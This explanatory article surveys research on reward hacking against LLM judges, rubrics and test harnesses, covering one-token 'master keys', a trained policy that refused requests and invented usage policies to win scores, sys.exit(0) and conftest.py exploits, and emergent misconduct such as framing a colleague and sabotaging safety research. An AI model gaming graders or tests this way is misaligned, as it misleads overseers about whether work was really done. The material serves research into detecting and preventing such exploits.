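Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judges of the time would accept a lone colon as a correct solution, even when they had a reference answer to compare it with. A reference answer should make grading easier, because the judge only has to decide whether the two answers match.

### A policy that stopped after its opening words

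Zhao and colleagues discovered the fault when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and replied YES (reward 1) or NO (reward 0). The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the initial policy rose sharply.

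The trained policy then answered 5,000 new questions. It wrote only "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases and only "Let's solve this problem step by step." in another 3%. The judge passed about 90% of these answers. The exploit was easy for the policy to find because models often open a real solution with such a phrase, and the policy only had to stop there.

### Ten master keys

Zhao and colleagues called such answers "master keys" and tested ten of them. Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three are the English openers "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution". The other three are the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

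They submitted each key as the answer to every question in five test sets, about 18,000 questions in all. Three sets contain mathematics problems at grade-school (GSM8K), high-school (MATH) and olympiad (AIME) level, and two contain general questions. No key answers any question, so the false-positive rate is the share of YES verdicts. The table gives average rates over the five sets for judges from 2024 and 2025. Other researchers had fine-tuned Omni-Judge and General-Verifier to check answers.

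| Judge | Blank or punctuation | English openers | "Solution" in other languages | All ten keys | Worst key and dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 85.9% | 78.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.3% | 79.9% | 58.5% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 27.9% | 8.1% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 20.3% | 19.9% | 0.6% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.6% | 17.2% | 6.7% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
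| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.1% | 17.2% | 2.6% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 12.5% | 15.7% | 0.1% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 3.8% | 12.0% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

A policy can exploit a judge with a single key that works, so the last column matters more in training than the averages. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems but "Solution" on only 0.1%. Acceptance rates also varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems but on none of the problems in one of the general sets.

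### Does the judge solve the problem itself?

Larger judges were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low false-positive rates and good accuracy on ordinary answers, but the false-positive rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge tends to solve the problem itself, compare its own result with the reference answer, and reply YES if the two match, without using the policy's answer. They sometimes saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this.

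To test the idea, they removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference. The 72-billion-parameter judge then had no question to solve, and its average false-positive rate fell to zero, from 87.6% on GSM8K and 54.0% on AIME.

Another of their experiments fits the hypothesis. They had judges write out their reasoning before each verdict and took the majority of five verdicts. Reasoning makes it easier for a judge to solve the problem, and it raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's false-positive rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. On AIME, where a model of that size could solve few problems, the rate rose only from 3.9% to 4.2%.

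Self-solving may explain much of the false acceptance in mathematics, but some judges also seem to lean towards YES whatever they receive. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the large judge accepted the keys 62.3% of the time with the question and still 50.1% without it, although a judge cannot solve a question it has not seen. Llama 3 8B, replying without written reasoning, accepted the keys on 82.0% of AIME problems, far more than it could have solved.

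*C2-Faith* (2026) points to another possible cause. When OpenAI's o4-mini checked reasoning steps that researchers had altered, the bad steps it accepted contained unusually many procedural phrases such as "let" and "just need". Judges may therefore favour language that sounds like progress, though this cannot explain why they accept a colon as an answer.

### The Master-RM patch

The patch builds on 160,000 graded answers that Su and colleagues had released. Each item contains a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a YES or NO grade from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues drew 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. These sentences typically restate the task without answering it, for example that the problem requires finding the mode, median and average of some donations, so Zhao and colleagues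 labelled all 20,000 NO. They also checked that none of the ten keys was among the sentences.

They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 items, minimising −log P(correct label) for each, and called the resulting judges Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B. RM stands for reward model, although both reply YES or NO. The fairest baseline is Multi-sub RM, which Su and colleagues had trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on only the original 160,000 items.

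| Judge | Average false-positive rate on the keys | Worst key and dataset | Agreement with humans (kappa) | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 86.8% |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1. Here it measures how well each judge's verdicts on 500 ordinary answers agree with the majority verdict of five of the researchers. VerifyBench-Hard is a public test of judges that are given a reference answer.

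Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the original data. The 20,000 openers removed most of the remaining false acceptances, with little effect on ordinary grading. Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B both had an agreement of 0.91 with GPT-4o on 2,500 ordinary answers, and accuracy on the standard VerifyBench fell from 95.00% to 94.45%.

### Keys outside the training set

The patch generalised to some extent, because judges trained on full English sentences also rejected punctuation and foreign words. But the ten keys are a weak test of this, because Multi-sub RM already rejected nearly all of them outside NaturalReasoning.

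Zhao and colleagues also looked for new keys by searching 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar in meaning to the known ones. The new key "Let's do this step by step." fooled GPT-4o on 50.0% of GSM8K questions. They tried the new keys only on GPT-4o, not on the Master-RM judges. Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhao and colleagues also did not train a policy against a Master-RM judge.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) ran both kinds of test on other judges. To find new keys, its search gives the judge model a question and a cue to begin a solution, collects likely continuations of up to seven tokens, and keeps those that turn a NO into a YES in the full grading prompt. A policy could plausibly write these strings during training, unlike the gibberish that other automated attacks tend to produce.

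According to Gupta and Joshi, five of ten training runs on MATH against an unpatched judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Fine-tuning the judge on the discovered keys cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses across two datasets. A new search still found keys that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so retesting only the old keys would have overstated their robustness.

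### Gaia2: code that overwhelmed the judge

An answer can also fool a judge by containing too much. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone. The benchmark's verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email or booking a cab, with a reference sequence written by human annotators. It checks fields such as email IDs by exact match and uses a language model to judge free text. In search tasks, the only action that changes something is the message that gives the user the answer, so success depends largely on how the judge rates that message.

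When the team used an early version of the verifier as a reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill this message with strings that resembled increasingly complex code. In one published example, the agent had to find the contact with whom the user had the most events. It said it had found the answer, then wrote long, nested if-statements that named nobody, and the judge accepted the message. The team added a second check on the message's style, identical for every task. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. The team doesn't report how often the exploit succeeded or how many honest messages the style check rejects.

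To test the verifier itself, the team alters copies of the reference sequences in ways that should either keep them valid or make them fail. Swapping two independent actions should keep a sequence valid, while replying to the wrong email should make it fail. The verifier passes a test if its verdict matches the expected one. Testers can run these checks quickly and look for both false positives and false negatives. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that the tests catch only behaviour that someone anticipated. Few people would have thought to test for the nested if-statements, for example. They also acknowledge that the altered copies may not resemble an agent's real runs.

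The team therefore also labelled 450 real runs by hand. The verifier matched the labels on 98% of them, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. As a baseline, the team gave the same language model all the criteria in one prompt. This baseline matched the labels on 72% of runs, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct. The runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, so the verifier's 99% may not hold for a policy trained against it.

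### What newer judges still accept

At least one judge from 2026 was much better at rejecting empty answers. *Who Teaches Which Token?* (2026) tested the judge in its training pipeline on 100 vague template answers, which were not the master keys but served a similar purpose. The judge accepted none of them. It also rejected 92% of fluent answers to a different question.

Wrong answers that address the question are harder to catch. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) paired Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 in one experiment on the ARC benchmark's grid puzzles. The critic model wrongly endorsed an answer in 20.2% of 119 cases and wrongly objected in 1.7%. In at least 89% of wrong acceptances on ARC, the judge adopted the answer's proposed rule and followed its worked examples without checking the rule against the held-out grid.

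### Self-play against a judge without a reference

Training can make such errors more common. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had one model, Qwen3-4B, both answer GSM8K questions and judge the answers without a reference. In each round, the model wrote four answers per question, and Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After self-play, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct, checked against a hidden answer key, stayed near 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the key, the acceptance rate did not inflate.

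The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy a follows from its two error rates:

gap = (1 − a) × false-positive rate − a × false-negative rate

The gap therefore cannot exceed 1 − a. Here that limit was 0.79, and the measured gap reached 0.735. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. With reasoning allowed, accuracy on a related test set was 84% and the gap was only 0.086. The danger is greatest on problems that the policy usually gets wrong.

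The errors transferred to other judges, unlike most of Adv-RM's attacks on preference reward models. Self-play raised the share of wrong answers that Gemma 3 12B accepted from 76% to 92%, although that model was not used in the training. A panel of three judges from different families still accepted 55% of wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. When Zhou used the panel as the reward, the policy learned to produce answers that all three accepted.

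The judge still had a false-positive rate of 71.9% when told to work out the solution before grading. Zhou then required it to write down its own final answer first and counted the policy's answer as correct only if the two matched, which lowered the rate to 1.2%. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, about 7% here. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. When used as the training reward, this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy did not improve.

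Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that judges go wrong because they solve the problem themselves, then check their own result against the reference and ignore the policy's answer. Zhou's remedy also has the judge produce its own result, but compares that result with the policy's answer, so an answer consisting only of a colon would fail.

Having a judge commit to a solution first works only if the judge can solve the task. In a coding test where judges chose among 16 programs for each problem, this method narrowed the gap between judged and actual success from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but widened it from 0.588 to 0.637 for one with 1.7 billion.

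The method also needs an answer that can be matched exactly, and open-ended writing has none. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models for such tasks against judges that reason before scoring. One model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. These answers scored well with gpt-oss-120b, the larger model whose gradings had been used to train the judges. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, they beat Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers about 90% of the time. The grading prompt already included a rule against score-seeking answers, which Liu and colleagues had added after seeing some in a preliminary experiment.

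## Rubrics and answer checks that omit part of the goal

A grader can apply its criteria correctly and still reward a bad answer, because the criteria leave out part of what the developers wanted. In a small example from *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The rubric covers only the capital, so the answer gets full marks, and a better judge would give it the same score. A judge that accepts a lone colon as a solution, by contrast, has misapplied its instructions.

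The two faults need different patches. If a judge misapplies a criterion, developers can switch to a more accurate judge or reword the criterion to make it harder to misread. If the criteria are incomplete, someone has to notice what is missing and revise them. To tell the faults apart, testers can give the same answers and rubric to stronger judges. If the stronger judges reverse the verdict, the original judge probably made a mistake. If they reach the same verdict with the rubric but choose a different answer without it, the rubric is probably incomplete.

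### One training judge and a panel of three

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), of the data company Scale AI, made both comparisons in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on open-ended questions, 12,519 in medicine and 19,806 in science. Each question had its own rubric from a collection called RubricHub. During training, one judge marked every criterion as met or not met, and the reward was

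R = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last scores 0.7. An answer meets a criterion about something to avoid by avoiding it.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the training twice in each field, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers at intervals but never supplied the training reward. The three models come from different developers, which makes a shared bias less likely. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

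When GPT-OSS-120B disagrees with the panel, the panel may be wrong. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had graded, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did. GPT-4o-mini did somewhat worse than GPT-OSS-120B and all the panel's members.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

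Larger policies did not help. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, also started near 39% and rose about 25 points. The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The 7-billion-parameter policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316.

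The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when only some were met, for example by accepting fewer items than required. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer left unstated, such as the required explanation for a recommendation. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mere mention of the topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The grading prompt already included an instruction to fail a criterion if any part of it was unmet, so repeating the instruction would probably achieve little. Splitting multi-part criteria into separate ones looks more promising.

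### The self-internalization gap

Because asking three frontier models about every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues devised a warning sign, the self-internalization gap, that requires only the policy. It relies on the policy writing answers that score far higher on the rubric when the rubric is in its prompt. On medical questions, the untrained model earned a panel reward of 0.25 without the rubric and 0.75 with it. Training should teach the policy to write the higher-scoring answers without seeing the rubric.

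To measure the gap, the researchers show the policy a question x with its rubric C and sample ten answers. For each answer o, they calculate the average log-probability per token that the same policy assigns to it with the rubric, ℓ(o | x, C), and without it, ℓ(o | x). The gap is

Δ = average of [ℓ(o | x) − ℓ(o | x, C)]

over the ten answers to each of 300 questions. Suppose the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, so that Δ = −0.3. If training raises the first figure to −0.7 and leaves the second alone, Δ rises to −0.1. The policy has moved closer to writing unaided what it would write with the rubric in view. The gap is normally negative, and −Δ estimates the KL divergence between the two ways of answering, adjusted for length.

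In all four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, Δ levelled off or fell midway, while the training reward kept rising almost to the last checkpoint. Developers could use the peak in Δ to decide when to stop training, although in the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping there would have saved less than two points of panel reward out of 100.

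The gap does not measure what a rubric leaves out, because both of its terms depend on the same rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but by then the policy's answers had become worse in several ways that the rubrics barely covered.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare that policy's final answers with those of the untrained model. The three judge models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table gives the judges' average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

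| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward the absence of errors or other faults carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and made more false claims. An extra sentence could earn points, and a mistake in it usually carried no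 penalty. This imbalance is hard to avoid because it is far easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. The evidence that the imbalance explains these results is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run.

A more accurate training judge reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B roughly halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and cut it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. Even with the more accurate judge, the policy trained on science won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model.

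The "rubric-free" judges still had criteria, because their prompt told them to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. The prompt's wording greatly affects the results. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that won 20.7% of comparisons with the untrained model under this prompt and 88.6% under a different one. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) supports the medical result with separate experiments, in which two other judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model in medicine, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. They disagreed almost completely about science, and both preferred the trained policy in creative writing.

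### Patching an incomplete rubric

Ryu and colleagues tried adding the missing criteria, using the same starting model and medical questions. Under the ordinary rubric reward, the trained policy beat the untrained model in only 3.1% of comparisons. They added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring that everything in the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct. This raised the figure to 4.3%, while giving more weight to the existing criteria about faults raised it to 8.5%. The new criteria may have helped so little partly because they made up a small share of the reward. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed average about 26 criteria, so with equal weights a policy that fails both new ones loses only 7% of the reward.

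A more effective patch was to grade every sentence. Ryu and colleagues define precision as the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and combine it with the rubric score, or coverage, in a harmonic mean:

reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

For example, if eight of an answer's 20 sentences are necessary and correct, and the answer covers 70% of the rubric, its precision is 0.4 and its reward is 0.51. Deleting ten useless sentences raises precision to 0.8 and the reward to 0.75, whereas the ordinary rubric reward stays at 0.70. A policy trained on the new reward won 68.0% of comparisons. Its answers were about 38% as long as those from ordinary rubric training, and coverage fell only from 35.7% to 32.5%. The weak point is the judge used to label sentences as necessary, because its labels correlated only moderately (0.53) with those of frontier models.

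*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up the scores, rather than to missing criteria alone. When scores are summed, a policy can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose a rubric for a medical emergency has three equally weighted criteria: send the patient to hospital, mention fluids and mention rest. An answer that mentions only fluids and rest scores 0.67. If the three criteria are grouped so that they count only when all are met, the same answer scores zero.

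The experiments trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on physicians' criteria that were not used in training. When the reward was an ordinary sum over the rubric criteria, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the rubric criteria, with their wording unchanged, raised the score to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Cutting the length of answers by 42% or changing the criteria's weights left it close to 26. The best version, which also rewrote each group and named conditions that would void it, reached only 36.8. On science rubrics, grouping alone recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost. Summation therefore explains only part of the loss.

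Grouping also has a drawback, because the judge must give one verdict on several requirements at once. Judges in the Scale experiments often accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion, so patching how criteria are combined could lead the judge to misapply them more often.

Developers can also look for omissions before training starts. In Yang and colleagues' method, a model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. After up to seven rounds, scoring with the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass. The method can find only defects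 that its models can generate and recognise.

A rubric that is adequate at the start of training may also become inadequate as the policy changes. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises rubrics during training to match the policy's current errors. In two comparisons, retraining from the beginning with the final rubric recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of the method's gains, which suggests that the sequence of revisions mattered as well as the rubric it produced.

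### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

A program can apply its criterion perfectly even when the criterion omits part of the goal. For example, a program that checks whether an answer follows formal instructions may not check whether it does what the user asked. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that earlier patches added a reward model or judge to check this, which took more memory and computation.

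In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a case in logic where the patch takes almost no extra work. They used SLR-Bench, a set of puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty introduced in *SLR* (2025). Each puzzle describes some trains, including which go east and which go west, and the model must write a general rule that explains the difference. In a minimal example, train0 has a red car called car0 and goes east, while train1 has a blue car called car1 and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

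The usual verifier runs the answer as a logic program and checks that it labels every eastbound train, and no westbound train, as eastbound. The one-line answer "train0 is eastbound" passes, although it contains no rule.

Helff and colleagues expose such answers by renaming the objects and running the same answer again. Train0 becomes t1, car0 becomes c1, and so on, while the colours stay the same. The red-car rule matches c1, which is still red, and labels t1 as eastbound. The one-line answer refers to a train by its old name, so it labels nothing and fails.

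| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | Pass | Pass |
| train0 is eastbound | Pass | Fail |
| A train is eastbound if it has car0 | Pass | Fail |

The last answer is written as a rule but still depends on a name. GPT-5 gave a longer answer of this kind, and GPT-5 Mini just listed ten trains.

Renaming cannot make a valid general rule wrong, so the stricter check adds no false negatives for such rules. Rubrics for medical answers have no comparable test that every good answer is sure to pass. But the renaming check catches only answers that depend on names. A model could instead describe the cars of each eastbound train in full, with one clause per train. That list would pass the check without stating a general rule, and testing it on new trains would be a better way to catch it.

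### Which models listed answers

Helff and colleagues tested 16 model configurations on 1,000 puzzles, and the team's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* later added many more configurations. The table shows a selection. The last column is the sum of the two before it, which is the score a model would get under the original check alone.

| Model | Passed with both sets of names | Passed only with the original names | Score on the original check |
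|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 79.5% | 8.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano, medium effort | 47.0% | 36.8% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 0.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 0% | 80.8% |
| o3 Mini | 62.2% | 14.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.2% | 0% | 32.2% |

GPT-5 Nano would rank above GPT-5 on the original check, although Nano found a real rule for fewer than half of the puzzles. Most of its exploits were on the harder puzzles. In the hardest quarter, it found a real rule for 3% of the puzzles and passed 184 of 250 by exploiting names.

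Reinforcement learning can teach models the exploit, but not all reasoning models use it, and more reasoning does not always make it more common. In the original tests, only models trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards used the exploit, and GPT-5 Mini used it 0, 32 and 83 times at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On the leaderboard, however, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 never used it, and GPT-OSS-120B used it 4 times at low effort, 57 at medium and 11 at high.

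### Training with the stricter check

To test whether the loose check could cause the behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps. The runs differed only in whether the reward came from the original puzzle or the renamed one. Throughout both runs, they measured the score on each version out of 10.

In the run with the original names, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The score on the original puzzles then kept rising while the score on the renamed ones levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the run with the renamed puzzles, the difference stayed close to zero. This is one pair of runs with a small model and one type of puzzle, but only the verifier differed, so it is good evidence that the loose check caused the model to learn the exploit. According to its *Isomorphic Perturbation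 Testing (IPT)* page, the team now publishes both checks with the dataset, so other developers can train on the strict one and use the loose one to count exploits.

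## Coding tests passed without working code: Anthropic's training experiments

A program written by a policy usually runs on the grader's computer, often in the same process as the tests, so the policy can write code that changes how the tests run without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied what a model learns when such code earns reward. They used coding environments (tasks together with the software that runs and scores them) from the company's production training. The models learned to exploit the tests, then misbehaved in situations unrelated to coding.

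### Three exploits and their fixes

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, rebuilt the experiment with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their environments accept the same three exploits as Anthropic's. Each breaks a different assumption built into the test harness, the software that runs the tests and records the results. Suppose the task is to write a function that adds two numbers, and the test is a Python script with the line `assert add(2, 3) == 5`, which stops the script with an error if the comparison is false.

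In the first exploit, the function returns an object that equals everything. Python lets a class define what `==` means, and this class makes it always return true. The harness therefore relies on a comparison that the submitted code can control. Writing the test as `5 == add(2, 3)` does not help, because Python uses the object's definition when the integer's does not cover that type. A better fix converts the returned value to plain text, such as JSON, and compares it with the expected answer in a separate process. This can create false negatives. For example, Python's standard JSON converter rejects NumPy integers, so the harness has to convert those first.

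The second exploit calls `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the program before the assertion runs. By convention, an exit code of 0 means that a program finished without an error, so a harness that checks only the exit code records a pass. The fix is to require a result for every test and treat a missing one as a failure. Those results must come from a process separate from the solution's, since code that can end its own process can also print a false report.

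The third exploit uses pytest, a common testing tool for Python. Pytest automatically loads any file named `conftest.py` in the test folder, and such a file can change how pytest reports results. The policy adds one that rewrites every outcome as "passed", even when the tests run and fail. The harness is reliable only if the policy's files cannot affect the test runner. To prevent the exploit, the harness can copy only the requested solution files into a clean folder and restore the tests and configuration from a trusted copy. Pytest can also ignore all `conftest.py` files, but honest solutions would then fail in the many projects that need their own.

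For simple functions, the harness can stop all three exploits by running the solution in its own process and folder, giving it only the inputs 2 and 3, and comparing the text it returns with an expected answer that only the harness holds. A program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers would still pass. Catching it requires testing on inputs that the policy has not seen.

### How the models learned to hack

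MacDiarmid and colleagues either described the exploits in the prompt or trained the model on synthetic documents about them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on the coding environments. Neither those environments nor Claude's weights are public, so other researchers have had to test the finding on different tasks and models.

Golechha and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. When the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack under most training settings. When the models instead learned of the exploits from about 70,000 synthetic documents and the prompt gave no hints, the two Olmo models learned to hack but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

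The documents mostly taught the models about the exploits without getting them into the habit of using them. After training on the documents, the models mentioned one of the exploits in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% before. But until reinforcement learning made it a habit, they hardly ever used an exploit on a coding task unless the prompt encouraged it.

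Once a model starts hacking, it can come to do so almost all the time within a few training steps. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made incorrect, so an honest solution would fail. Their environment accepted two exploits, exiting early and returning stored answers. After just 24 steps, the runs that had learned to hack did so on nearly every attempt. GRPO then stopped changing the models in those runs because every answer earned the same reward.

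### Misconduct outside the coding tasks

In Anthropic's experiments, models that had learned to reward hack also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research, among other misconduct. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that develops from training on one narrow kind. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character in general, so rewarding cheating also strengthens other bad traits.

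The UK replication found a weaker and less consistent effect. In one of its tests, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if the firm catches another human manager breaking the rules, and the model can fabricate a violation. The table shows how often models did so, along with an average over all the misconduct tests. The rows for models that learned from the prompt show some of the most misaligned runs, not typical ones.

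| Model | Source of the exploits | Average misconduct rate | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% |

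Hacking does not explain all of these figures. When Golechha and colleagues ran the same training with the exploits disabled, the 7-billion-parameter model still drifted slightly towards misconduct. Its high rates are therefore weaker evidence of an effect from hacking than the 32-billion-parameter model's lower rates, which clearly exceeded that model's baseline. GPT-OSS 120B barely changed when it learned to hack from the prompt.

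Jose and Stastny found a clearer link between hacking and misconduct. In their runs, misconduct rose at about the same time as hacking, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. Training on a patched version of the same environment also kept misconduct low, so fixing the grader in advance prevented both problems. But a developer can only fix flaws that someone has found. The alternatives leave the grader unchanged and try to change what the policy does or learns.

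### Telling a model not to cheat

Telling a model not to cheat used to make little difference on its own. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 still hacked in 70% to 95% of attempts when told not to. Training can teach a model to disregard such an instruction. In the UK replication, the prompts forbade the exploits, but the reward depended mainly on passing the tests, so the policy got more reward by hacking anyway.

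The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). But *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that the documentation of recent frontier models still records reward hacking.

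### Penalizing detected hacks

A developer who can detect hacks during training can remove the reward for them. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tried this on two small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, that were allowed to rewrite their own tests. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing all the tests earned another 3.

Without a penalty, training went through three phases. For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but put in new checks that their own programs failed. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, but rarely succeeded on the medium and hard problems in the training set. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail.

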